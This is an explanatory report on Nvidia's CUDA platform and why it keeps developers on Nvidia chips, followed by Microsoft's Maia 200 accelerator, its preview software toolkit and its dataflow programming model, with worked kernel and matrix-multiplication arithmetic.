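# Microsoft's Maia 200 software toolkit and Nvidia's CUDA

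## What is CUDA, and why does it keep developers on Nvidia chips?

CUDA is the software platform programmers use to run general computation on graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, the dominant supplier of chips for artificial intelligence. It consists of a programming language, compilers, libraries, diagnostic tools and drivers, and it works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia announced it in November 2006, long before anyone trained a large language model, and developers have since built most AI software on it. A company that designs a competing chip therefore has to supply software too. In January 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 200, its own chip for running AI models, along with a preview of a software toolkit that Reuters described as aimed at CUDA.

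Nvidia's GPUs and Maia 200 are both accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). An ordinary processor, or CPU, runs the main program and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator. That arithmetic adjusts the numbers inside a model during training, and runs the finished model during inference to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply.

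### From one line of Python to the chip

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework for the Python language. A PyTorch program might contain the line `c = a @ b`, where *a* and *b* are matrices stored in the memory of an Nvidia GPU. This line, which contains no code specific to Nvidia, multiplies the two matrices, so each entry of *c* is the sum c_ij = Σ_k a_ik · b_kj. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, computing *c* takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions.

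PyTorch first translates the line into an operator, a named mathematical step that the framework recognizes. It then passes the operator to a backend, the part of a framework or compiler that produces or selects code for one kind of chip. By default, PyTorch does this one operator at a time while the program runs, as *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) explains. For a matrix multiplication, the Nvidia backend calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. A user can also ask PyTorch to compile the whole model in advance. The compiler still uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplications, but it merges many smaller operators, such as additions and normalizations, into combined programs written in Triton, an open-source language for writing such programs.

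A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator and carries out one or more operators. cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication, each suited to particular matrix sizes, number formats and GPUs, and it picks one for each case. A kernel's name can encode these details. Chu and Li give the example `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`, which multiplies single-precision matrices, targets GPUs of version 8.0, and computes the result in tiles of 128 by 32 numbers.

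Nvidia's engineers wrote and compiled the cuBLAS kernels long before the user's line ran. A compiler translates code from one language into another, usually one closer to the machine. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* traces the steps with a simpler kernel, one that adds two lists of numbers. Thousands of threads on the GPU run the same few lines at once, and each uses its position to calculate which pair of numbers to add. With threads in blocks of 256, thread 5 of block 3 handles element 3 × 256 + 5 = 773. A list of a million numbers takes 3,907 blocks, and a check against the list's length keeps the 192 surplus threads from writing past the end.

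Nvidia's compiler, NVCC, splits such a source file in two, sending the CPU part to an ordinary C++ compiler and turning the GPU part into PTX, an intermediate instruction language for an idealized Nvidia GPU. A second program then turns the PTX into machine code for one real version of the hardware. The finished library can include machine code for several versions of the hardware, along with the PTX.

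*The CUDA platform*, a chapter of Nvidia's programming guide, compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU. In the last step, the driver loads whichever machine code best suits the installed GPU. If none fits, it compiles the PTX on the spot and saves the result for next time. The GPU then runs the kernel and writes *c* to its memory.

### The layers of CUDA

CUDA's core language is C++ with a few additions: a keyword that marks a function as a kernel, a notation for launching it, and variables that give each thread its position. A runtime library reserves GPU memory, copies data in and out, and starts kernels. Ian Buck, who led the creation of CUDA and is now an Nvidia vice-president, recalled in Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* that the aim was to change C "as little as possible" while letting the demanding part of a program run on thousands of cores.

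Few people write their own matrix multiplication in this language, because a straightforward version is slow. If each thread computed one entry of *c* by fetching a full row of *a* and a full column of *b* from the GPU's main memory, the chip would read every input number 4,096 times, ignoring caches. A better kernel loads pieces of the matrices into fast on-chip memory and uses them to compute a 128-by-128 tile of the result, which cuts the reads to 32 per number. Overlapping the loading with the arithmetic speeds it up further, as does using Tensor Cores, the units on Nvidia's GPUs that multiply small matrices directly. cuBLAS provides kernels with these optimizations for linear algebra, and cuDNN does the same for operations specific to neural networks, such as convolutions and recurrent layers.

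Large models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several and use a third library, NCCL, to move data between the GPUs. When eight GPUs share the same multiplication, each can hold an eighth of the columns of *a* and the matching rows of *b*. Each GPU then computes a partial product the same size as *c*, and *c* is the sum of the eight. NCCL adds the partial products and returns the total to every GPU in an operation called an all-reduce, one of several group exchanges, or collectives, that it provides.

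CUDA also includes tools for finding out why a program is slow or wrong. Nsight Systems records a timeline of every kernel. Nsight Compute reruns kernels and reads hardware counters to measure things such as how much data a kernel moved and how busy it kept the Tensor Cores. Other tools debug programs and check for memory errors. Engineers tuning a kernel spend much of their time in these tools, so a rival chip needs equivalents before anyone can program it well.

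### Twenty years of use

Buck told Computer Weekly that Nvidia spent billions on CUDA and made no money from it for ten years. The decisive use came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained with CUDA on two Nvidia GPUs (Peddie, 2026, *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*).

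Peddie also reports Nvidia's latest count of its developers, more than 11 million, from a supercomputing conference in November 2026. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier figures. Nvidia's *Business*, the opening item of its February 2026 annual filing, gives a figure of over 7.5 million people using "CUDA and our other software tools." Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA*, published a month later, gives 6 million CUDA developers. The filing's figure covers a wider group than the March one, and the November figure, for people who build on CUDA "across the computing stack," may cover a wider group still. None of the three figures separates people who write kernels from people who only call software that contains them, though the two groups pose quite different problems for a company trying to win developers away.

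### What ties a PyTorch user to Nvidia

Developers who write only PyTorch have no CUDA code of their own, and a line such as `c = a @ b` can stay the same on any accelerator with a working PyTorch backend. The software beneath that line ties them to Nvidia. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alternatives to the GPU, calls software the largest practical barrier to adopting them, and puts more weight on immature compilers and kernels than on a lack of raw capability.

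A new chip first needs coverage, meaning a kernel for every operator that a model uses. A missing kernel can stop the model or send that step back to the much slower CPU. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), which concerns Meta's MTIA accelerator, started from 629 operators in PyTorch's own test suite. It excluded 61 that the chip or the test system could not handle, including those that need complex numbers. The remaining 568 came with more than 20,000 tests. Nvidia's coverage also extends well beyond AI. Peddie puts the company's CUDA-X collection at over 1,000 libraries, for fields from drug discovery to finance.

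An operator can work and still be slow, so users also depend on kernels that specialists have tuned by hand. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of one) to the others. Attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V are matrices derived from the text and d is the number of columns in Q and K. For 8,192 tokens, the intermediate table QKᵀ has 67 million entries. A standard implementation writes that table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention computes it tile by tile in on-chip memory, keeping a running maximum and a running sum so that the result is still exact. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention. PyTorch users can get this speedup without knowing the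 kernel exists. On a chip without an equivalent kernel, the same model gives the same answers but costs more to run.

Nvidia keeps adding to these gains. According to Buck, 400 of its engineers spent four months on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, and made it run four times as fast on the same hardware. That is more than 130 person-years of work on one model, although Buck added that 95% of what they learned applies to others. The fourfold figure is Nvidia's own, and part of the speedup came from switching to four-bit numbers, which changes the precision as well as the code. Still, customers did none of the work. Peddie says that a software company likewise benefits from tuning that Nvidia maintains when it calls a routine from one of Nvidia's libraries.

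New research also tends to reach Nvidia's chips first. In November 2026, *FLAMIA* (2026) introduced faster attention kernels for training, with code from Yandex's research group, and benchmarked them on two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and the B300. Its four-bit kernel takes its basic structure from one that another project had released for the same generation of chips. Each public release like this makes the next kernel for Nvidia chips easier to write. A PyTorch user who wants a new method in the month it appears will usually need the chip the researchers used.

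Whole research fields can come to depend on Nvidia chips. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), written for researchers who simulate atoms with neural networks, describes a field that computes mostly on Nvidia GPUs and uses other makers' chips in supporting roles. It attributes this to the maturity of CUDA and the open-source software around it. It also says that small research groups struggle to move to new hardware on their own, and that the field's libraries, which support many kinds of chip, reduce the risk of dependence.

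### What ties a kernel writer

Developers who write kernels have all of these reasons to stay with Nvidia, plus the CUDA code they have already written. That code does not run on AMD, Intel or Apple GPUs without significant rewriting, according to *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026), though AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads offer CUDA-like languages that make it easier to translate.

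Developers' skill is harder to replace. FlashAttention-4 is the leading attention kernel on Blackwell, the GPU generation that Nvidia launched in 2024. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated kernel design, explains that some groups of threads in the kernel load data, others compute the softmax, and others rescale the running result whenever the maximum changes. According to the paper, improving such a design takes deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and profiling. Much of that knowledge concerns units that exist only on Nvidia's chips. An engineer who moves to a different accelerator can still use general ideas such as tiling, but has to relearn how long each operation takes and which operations can overlap.

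Peddie observes that a large pool of CUDA developers also helps employers hire faster, and that it raises switching costs for any team that writes directly to CUDA. Third-party tools deepen the investment in CUDA. For example, Chu and Li built a tool that is useful only to people on Nvidia hardware. They built it because Nsight Compute does not record which PyTorch operator caused each measurement, and the clocks in Nvidia's two profilers drift apart by 10 to 100 microseconds per kernel. Their tool matches the two profilers' records by the order in which kernels ran.

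CUDA lets a team run its existing code on newer GPUs. Machine code for one Nvidia GPU runs only on closely related GPUs. For example, code for version 8.6 loads on version 8.9, but not on 8.0 or 9.0. PTX has no such upper limit, because the driver can compile it for any later GPU. A program that a company built in 2018 for the Turing generation can therefore run on a Blackwell GPU from 2025 without a rebuild. Nvidia (2026), in its annual letter to shareholders, argues that this keeps older systems valuable, and calls customers' confidence to build on its platform "one of the deepest moats we have created."

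For the most demanding kernels, the protection is weaker than the letter suggests. Starting with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, some features, mostly for programming the Tensor Cores, exist only on one version of the hardware. Nvidia warns in a developer post on CUDA 12.9 that code using them will not run on any later GPU, even as PTX. Variants within one generation can differ too. *MpFA* (2026) finds that attention kernels for one Blackwell design cannot fully exploit another, which needs kernels redesigned around the way it moves data. The people who write the fastest kernels therefore rewrite them every few years even if they stay with Nvidia, so moving to another maker's chip takes them less extra work than it first appears. Nvidia says most developers never use these features, and those who use them through a ready-made library can leave the problem to the library's authors.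 Compatibility gives this larger group a stronger reason to stay with Nvidia.

### Why inference needs fewer kernels

A company that serves one large model to millions of people uses only a small part of what CUDA offers, because language models are repetitive. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), for example, has 12 layers with identical structure, so one matrix-multiplication kernel can perform the same step in all of them. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of accelerators, built its inference test by profiling representative language models and extracting a compact set of their most frequent operators, together with the matrix sizes in which they occur.

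Inference also doesn't need whole classes of operator used in training, such as loss functions, which measure a model's error, and "backward" operators, which calculate how to correct it. Both appear among the 110 general PyTorch operators in *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written by AI. The benchmark also includes 50 operators from vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. Both sets are selected samples, so their ratio does not measure how much smaller the task is for inference.

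A model with few operators can still need many kernels. Chu and Li found that PyTorch compiles GPT-2 into hundreds of distinct Triton kernels, because its compiler merges neighboring operators in many combinations. The compiler writes these kernels automatically, so the maker of a new chip can cover them with one good compiler backend and save its engineers' time for the few kernels that account for most of the running cost, chiefly matrix multiplication and attention.

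Whether that time is worth spending depends on how many chips the work will serve. If tuning a model's kernels costs F dollars, and each accelerator saves s dollars over its life compared with an Nvidia GPU, the savings exceed the cost once the fleet is larger than F/s chips. With made-up but plausible values of $50 million and $5,000, the threshold is 10,000 chips. A large cloud company can pass that with one popular model, but a university laboratory with 64 GPUs and a new experiment every week can't. Some evidence from training suggests that the performance gap with Nvidia closes on narrow, well-known workloads. Peddie cites industry benchmark results of June 2026 in which AMD's MI355X came within about 5 to 6% of Nvidia's B200 on two language-model tasks.

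The work continues after the first deployment because models and serving software keep changing. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that Huawei's version of the serving engine trailed the main one, and that a working system depended on a particular engine version, set of patches and configuration. Changing any of these could silently alter the results, so every upgrade meant patching, tuning and checking again.

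## What did Microsoft release with Maia 200?

On January 26, 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 200, a chip for inference that succeeds one it introduced in 2023. In the announcement post, *Maia 200*, cloud chief Scott Guthrie said the chip has 216 GB of main memory and a peak speed of more than 10 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. He said it delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft was already running, and that the first chips were in a data center near Des Moines, Iowa.

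The same post opened sign-ups for a preview of the Maia SDK (software development kit), a toolkit for building and tuning models for the chip. Guthrie listed PyTorch support, a Triton compiler, a library of tuned kernels, a low-level language called NPL, a simulator, and a cost calculator. A longer post that day by two of the executives behind the chip, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), left out the cost calculator but added a profiler, a debugger, and a suite for quantization and validation. Both posts cover the software in only a few paragraphs, and some tools are only named in a list.

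### What each part is for

The simulator imitates Maia in software, and Dighe and Levin say teams can use it to prototype models before they have the hardware. Its speed predictions may be more reliable than they would be for a GPU, because Maia programs specify what each on-chip memory holds and there are no caches to make timings vary. Microsoft engineers Xu, Heddes and colleagues reported in *Maia 200* (August 2026) that repeated timings of the same matrix multiplication hardly differed.

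Guthrie presented the cost calculator and the simulator together as a way to find savings early in a program's life. Microsoft did not say whether "cost" means money or time on the chip. If it means money, the calculator could help a team estimate how much each Maia chip would save compared with a GPU, and whether moving its software to Maia would pay for itself.

Work on the model begins in PyTorch. Microsoft's backend for Maia draws mostly on the kernel library, the toolkit's counterpart to cuBLAS, so developers whose models use only common operators should not have to write kernels. If a model is too big for one chip, the Microsoft Collective Communication Library (MCCL) moves data between chips, as NCCL does for Nvidia. MCCL selects a method based on the size of the data. For small messages, each chip can send its share directly to all the others, which is quickest. For large ones, the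 chips can pass pieces around a ring, which keeps every link busy. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on eight chips with an all-gather, in which every chip collects the data of all the others, and reached 94% of the network's theoretical bandwidth.

It is hard to tell how complete the PyTorch support is. Guthrie promised "a complete set of tools" in January, but in August Xu and colleagues wrote that the compilers offer "basic support" for PyTorch and Triton. They did run a whole language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from PyTorch on one chip using standard kernels, and checked it against existing GPU versions. They reported 2,434 tokens per second, more than 70% of their estimated maximum. They don't explain this figure, but it probably covers several requests served at once. Reading the model's roughly 15 GB of weights once per token at the chip's 7 TB per second would limit a single conversation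 to about 460 tokens per second.

The next job is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. According to Dighe and Levin, Maia 200 does four-bit arithmetic twice as fast as eight-bit and eight times as fast as the 16-bit format BF16. Smaller numbers also take less time to read from memory. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB at four. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read essentially all the weights, which takes 20 milliseconds at 16 bits and 5 at four. Xu and colleagues give 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical target for a service with a person waiting, so the 16-bit version would leave little time for anything else.

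However, four bits can represent only 16 values, and careless rounding can spoil a model's answers. The validation tools are presumably meant to catch this before the model is deployed. Microsoft has not said which tests they run.

Developers can write their own kernels in Triton or NPL when the library lacks one they need or has one that is too slow for their model. Dighe and Levin recommend Triton for producing kernels quickly, while NPL gives the programmer explicit control over where data sits and when it moves. The debugger helps when a new kernel crashes or gives wrong results. Once the kernel works, the profiler shows where it spends its time, so the developer can change it and measure again.

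### Reuters and Microsoft on the toolkit's purpose

The comparison with CUDA came from the Reuters article *Microsoft rolls out next generation of its AI chips*, in which Nellis wrote that the new tools "take aim at one of Nvidia's biggest competitive advantages with developers." Nellis singled out Triton, which "takes on the same tasks as Cuda," and added that many Wall Street analysts consider CUDA Nvidia's biggest advantage.

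Neither Guthrie nor Dighe and Levin mention CUDA or Nvidia. Guthrie compares the chip with Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's seventh-generation TPU, and presents the toolkit as a way to "build and optimize models for Maia 200." Microsoft (2026) describes it similarly in a press release. Guthrie comes closest to Nellis's theme when he promises "easy model porting across heterogeneous hardware accelerators," meaning between Maia and whatever else a customer uses. Microsoft has a commercial reason not to mention Nvidia. Nellis notes that the big cloud companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and Dighe and Levin stress that Maia shares data centers and management software with Azure's GPUs.

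Nellis's comparison is also imprecise. Triton is for writing kernels, which is only one of CUDA's functions. Other parts of Microsoft's toolkit correspond to CUDA's libraries and diagnostic tools. Using Triton also doesn't require switching away from Nvidia's GPUs, since PyTorch's own compiler generates Triton code for them.

The two descriptions imply different tests of success. If Microsoft's engineers can move large models onto Maia with little effort, the toolkit has done what Guthrie promised in his post, even if no outside developer gives up CUDA. To threaten Nvidia's hold on developers, Microsoft would have to persuade people outside the company to learn the tools and keep using them.

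### Who could get it

Guthrie invited "developers, AI startups and academics" to sign up for the preview. TechRadar's Moore also lists frontier AI labs and contributors to open-source models in *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator*. Guthrie did not say how Microsoft would choose among applicants.

Developers who joined the preview did not necessarily get access to a chip. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use servers running on Maia 200. Moore wrote only that wider availability was "coming soon." An outside developer could therefore write and simulate a kernel, but Microsoft had not announced when they could run it on a rented Maia 200.

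The toolkit was still in preview in the spring, according to *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute*, a Techzine article based on an interview with Andrew Wall, the general manager of Maia. Wall expected few customers to think about Maia, because they would use Azure's services and Azure would choose a suitable chip. Techzine expected most of those who program Maia directly to use PyTorch or Triton, and the few who want the deepest access to use NPL.

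Microsoft said more about the hardware in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) shows that the software part of the talk mainly covered MCCL and kernels that Microsoft had tuned to the chip. Xu and colleagues explicitly left the software stack out of their paper. When Microsoft presented the next chip, Maia 300, in October, it again emphasized internal use. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reported that Maia would become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products from 2027.

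As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have opened the preview to everyone or published the toolkit's documentation, source code or license. Triton is open source, but a company can still keep private the backend that turns Triton code into instructions for its own chip. Much of CUDA is closed too, but anyone can download it, read the manuals and search for other people's solutions to error messages.

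The lack of public documentation also makes Microsoft's claims hard to check. Without a list of supported operators, outsiders cannot tell whether "PyTorch support" means the few dozen operators that common language models use or most of the 568 that Meta's engineers set out to cover for their MTIA chip.

### What carried over from Maia 100

Most of the toolkit predates Maia 200. At Hot Chips in August 2024, Xu and Ramakrishnan presented an SDK for the first Maia chip with nearly the same parts (*Inside Maia 100*, 2024). They called its kernel library "cuBLAS-like" and its collectives "NCCL-like," so Microsoft's engineers were openly modeling their software on Nvidia's well before Reuters made the comparison.

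One of Microsoft's slides shows a short PyTorch script that loads Mistral-7B, an open language model, and has it complete a sentence. To move the script from an Nvidia GPU to Maia, the programmer changes `device = "cuda"` to `device = "maia"`. Microsoft advertised this as a single-line change, but the slide also adds `import torch.maia`, which loads the Maia backend. The device name determines where PyTorch puts the model's weights, and therefore which backend it uses.

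Changing the device name is enough only if the Maia backend supports the operators a model uses. Mistral-7B is a favorable example because Xu and Ramakrishnan promised support for the operators used in popular language models. A model that calls a kernel written in CUDA would still need a replacement for that kernel. The slide also doesn't include speeds. In a post with the same title, Xu and Ramakrishnan said the backend supported both of PyTorch's modes, running operators one at a time and compiling the whole model.

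The table compares the parts that Microsoft named for the two chips.

| Job | Maia 100 (2024) | Maia 200 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running PyTorch models | PyTorch backend | PyTorch support |
| Writing portable kernels | Triton compiler | Triton compiler |
| Writing kernels with full control | Maia API | NPL |
| Ready-made kernels | Maia kernel library | Tuned kernel libraries |
| Exchanging data between chips | MCCL | MCCL |
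| Working without a chip | `maia-sim` | Simulator |
| Estimating cost | None named | Cost calculator |
| Finding errors | `maia-gdb`, plug-in for the VS Code editor | Debugger |
| Measuring performance | `maia-prof`, `maia-mon` | Profiler |
| Shrinking and checking models | Quantization and validation tools | Quantization and validation suite |

Microsoft had already adopted Triton for Maia 100. In an earlier post on that chip, it explained that AI chips usually need kernels written specially for them, and that it chose Triton because it wanted the accelerators in Azure to be interchangeable. Microsoft also promised support for ONNX Runtime, another open-source system for running models, but does not mention it in its posts on the Maia 200 toolkit.

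The 2024 slides explain the individual tools better than anything Microsoft published in 2026. They describe `maia-sim` as an emulator that lets a programmer develop kernels on a local machine. Other tools analyze crashes and look for race conditions, errors in which one part of the chip uses data before another has finished preparing it. MCCL already offered all 11 communication operations on the slide comparing it with NCCL. Some of the names would be familiar to Nvidia users. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Maia 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* comments with amusement on `maia-smi`, a device-management tool whose name echoes Nvidia's `nvidia-smi`.

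The low-level language is now called NPL. Its 2024 counterpart, the Maia API, also made the programmer control everything explicitly, which made programs longer. Xu and Ramakrishnan showed that FlashAttention took thousands of lines in the Maia API and hundreds in Triton. It is unclear whether NPL grew out of the API or replaced it.

Access to the SDK changed more than its components did. In 2024, Xu and Ramakrishnan presented the SDK as a quick way to deploy models to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and Neowin's *Microsoft shares more details on Maia 100, its first custom AI chip* said it was unclear whether Microsoft would open up the chip. The 2026 preview at least let outsiders apply for the software.

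Kernels tuned for the old chip probably did not carry over so easily. Maia 100 has 64 small computing units, called tiles, in 16 clusters, while Maia 200 has 36 to 40 larger ones in four. On-chip memory shrank from about 500 MB to 272 MB, and the number formats changed. A kernel that kept 400 MB of data in on-chip memory on Maia 100 could not do so on Maia 200. The Triton compiler can divide up the work again for the new chip, but an engineer has to do this by hand for a kernel written in the Maia API.

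## How is Maia 200 programmed?

A programmer writing a GPU kernel describes the work of one thread, and the hardware schedules the threads. A program for Maia 200 instead queues instructions for separate units that copy data, multiply matrices or process vectors, and specifies what each instruction must wait for. It also places every piece of data in the chip's fast memory. Xu and colleagues call this design "Software Defined Locally Accessed Dataflow." Because of this design, a kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU does not carry over to Maia, even when both chips do the same arithmetic.

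### From threads to queues

An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each processor on the GPU keeps many warps in progress, and when one warp is waiting for data from main memory, a hardware scheduler switches to another that is ready. Hardware caches keep copies of recently used data nearby. With enough threads, a simple kernel can run reasonably well even if its author did not plan the scheduling or caching.

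Nvidia's tutorial kernel, which adds two lists of numbers, relies on this hardware. A Maia version could divide a million pairs among 36 of the chip's tiles, about 27,800 each. A tile's vector processor handles 128 single-precision numbers at once, so it would need 218 vector additions. A DMA engine, a unit that only moves data, must first copy the tile's share of both lists into local memory, and a DMA engine copies the sums back afterwards. The program has to request these copies and delay the additions until the inputs arrive. The CUDA source contains no instructions for this, so a line-by-line translation would not produce them.

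The fastest GPU kernels already look more like Maia programs. In FlashAttention-4, some warps load data while others compute, which is called warp specialization. Xu and colleagues note that the loading warps use ordinary threads, whereas Maia has dedicated engines for loading. Nvidia added its own dedicated copying unit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, in the Hopper generation. Xu and colleagues say that this unit fits awkwardly with the GPU's thread system, and that Nvidia had to redesign its matrix instructions for Blackwell in a way that broke compatibility.

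They also write that GPUs put fine-grained control of copying out of typical programmers' reach. That is too strong for experts, who get some of this control from the Tensor Memory Accelerator. Engineers who have tuned kernels for Hopper or Blackwell already plan how to overlap copying with arithmetic, though they would have to rewrite their code for Maia.

### Tiles, clusters and two levels of memory

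A Maia tile contains a tensor unit for matrix multiplication and convolution, a vector processor for other steps such as softmax, DMA engines, and a small control processor. Nine or ten tiles form a cluster, and four clusters make up the chip.

Each tile has its own fast memory, and each cluster has a larger one that its tiles share. Together these memories hold 272 MB. Dighe and Levin don't give the split, but Xu and colleagues put the memory for each tensor unit's inputs and outputs at about 3 MB. If the tiles have little other memory, each cluster's shared memory is roughly 40 MB. Both levels are scratchpads, so data enters or leaves only when the program moves it. ServeTheHome's live report from Hot Chips labels them L1 and L2 caches, which describes their position but not how they work.

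At full speed on four-bit or eight-bit numbers, each tensor unit reads about 4 TB of data per second. Across 36 tiles, that comes to 147 TB per second, 21 times what main memory can deliver, so a good kernel has to use each number many times once it is on the chip. Xu and colleagues calculate that a tile's memory holds enough data for more than 700 clock cycles of work, or about a third of a microsecond, which gives the DMA engines time to fetch the next batch.

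Programs can access main memory less often in several ways. Dighe and Levin describe attention kernels that keep pieces of Q, K and V and partial products in tile memory. Tiles in the same cluster can read and write each other's memory directly. The chip can also fetch a piece of a matrix from main memory once and send copies to several clusters.

Microsoft chose scratchpads partly because caches take up space and use energy. In studies that Xu and colleagues cite, a cache's bookkeeping circuits had an overhead of 30 to 35% in area and energy and added 10 to 15% to the delay. In one of those studies, scientific programs ran 13% faster on average after programmers moved them by hand from caches to scratchpads, a modest gain for a lot of manual work. Xu and colleagues accept that caches make it much quicker to get a first version of a program running. They also accept that the loss from using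 a cache has a mathematical limit, because a cache that discards the least recently used data and is twice the size of a scratchpad misses at most twice as often as the best possible plan for the scratchpad.

Scratchpads are useful when software can plan data movement in advance. Xu and colleagues argue that this is possible for most AI models because their operators are "data oblivious," meaning that the addresses a kernel reads depend on the sizes of the matrices and not on the numbers in them. For example, a kernel that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices reads the same addresses whatever numbers they contain.

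Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, which are chosen only while the model is running. On Maia, the tensor unit calculates a score for each expert, the vector processor evaluates the scores, and the control processor in the same tile starts copy operations that the program has prepared. Xu and colleagues say Maia 200 was designed for such models but give no measurements of one.

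### How instructions wait for each other

Maia has control processors at three levels: the chip, the cluster and the tile. They run the user's control programs, written in C or C++, and leave the heavy arithmetic to the other units. A control program places instructions in hardware queues for the DMA engines, tensor units and vector processors. It usually runs slightly ahead of them so that they always have instructions waiting.

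These units work independently, so the program uses semaphores, which are hardware counters, to stop a tensor unit from multiplying data that has not arrived. An instruction can wait for up to two semaphores to reach chosen values before it starts, and can change up to two when it finishes. In their 2024 slides on Maia 100, Xu and Ramakrishnan wrote this as a command that lists the semaphores to wait for, the arguments, and the semaphores to signal.

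Suppose a tile has to multiply a long series of matrix pieces, two at a time. It has two buffers in its memory, each with room for one pair, so that a DMA engine can fill one while the tensor unit works on the other. Each buffer could have a semaphore called `free`, which starts at 2, and another called `ready`, which starts at 0. The instructions for one buffer would then look like this:

| Unit | Waits until | Action | Signals when finished |
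|---|---|---|---|
| DMA engine | `free` is at least 1, then subtracts 1 | Copies a piece of *a* | Adds 1 to `ready` |
| DMA engine | `free` is at least 1, then subtracts 1 | Copies a piece of *b* | Adds 1 to `ready` |
| Tensor unit | `ready` is at least 2, then subtracts 2 | Multiplies the pieces and adds the product to a running total | Adds 2 to `free` |

Once the control program has queued enough of these instructions, the units can continue without communicating with it. A mistake in the conditions can be hard to find. If the tensor unit doesn't wait for `ready`, it may multiply old data, but only when the copy is late. If it never signals `free`, the DMA engine waits forever and the kernel hangs. GPU programmers face similar problems with asynchronous copies, but for an ordinary load, the GPU automatically stalls a warp until its data arrives.

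### One matrix multiplication in numbers

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with `c = a @ b` takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. A Maia tensor unit can do 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle on four-bit numbers (FP4). Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so at 2 GHz the unit can do 262 trillion operations per second (262 Tflop/s). Its BF16 rate is one eighth of that. Xu and colleagues tested a chip with 36 active tiles, which has a BF16 peak of 36 × 262 / 8, or about 1,180 Tflop/s. At that rate, the matrix multiplication takes at least 116 microseconds.

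To get close to this limit, the program has to keep all 36 tiles busy. A simple plan is to give each cluster a quarter of the columns of *c*, which requires all of *a* and a quarter of *b*. The program then divides each cluster's part of *c* into blocks and shares them among its nine tiles. With blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, there are 64 per cluster, so one tile computes eight and the others compute seven. Each block takes 16.4 microseconds, so the whole job takes 131 microseconds. With blocks of 128 by 128, there are 256 per cluster. The busiest tile computes 29 at 4.1 microseconds each, so the job takes 119 microseconds.

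The smaller blocks spread the work more evenly, but they need more copying. A tile uses each number it loads 128 times instead of 256, so it has to fetch data from cluster memory twice as fast. The better size depends on whether the DMA engines can copy data that fast.

For each 128-by-128 block, the tile needs 128 full rows of *a* and 128 full columns of *b*, about 2.1 MB in total. The program can split this data into 16 pairs of pieces, about 131 KB per pair, because loading it all at once would leave too little of the tile's 3 MB for the next block's data. The tensor unit takes 512 cycles, about a quarter of a microsecond, to multiply one pair. While it does, the DMA engine fills the other buffer with the next pair, using the semaphores in the table.

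Main memory is fast enough for this multiplication. The three matrices take up 33.6 MB each, and moving all three once at 7 TB per second takes about 14 microseconds, far less than the arithmetic takes. Multiplying two square BF16 matrices of side *n* takes 2*n*³ operations and moves 6*n*² bytes, or *n*/3 operations per byte. The chip can do about 169 operations in the time it takes to move one byte (1,180 Tflop/s divided by 7 TB per second), so memory limits the speed of multiplications with *n* below about 507, and arithmetic limits larger ones.

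Language models fall on both sides of this line. When a model processes a prompt, it can handle thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic usually limits its speed. When it generates a reply for one user, it multiplies a single row of numbers by each weight matrix. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about one operation per byte, and the tensor units are idle more than 99% of the time.

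Serving several users together helps because they share the weights. For the widest layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the open model that Microsoft tested, the break-even point is about 180 users. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, which stores the results for earlier tokens that attention reads at every step. Microsoft can also set different clock speeds for different parts of the chip, so on chips that mainly generate tokens, it can slow the computing units and keep the memory fast.

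### Measured speeds on one chip

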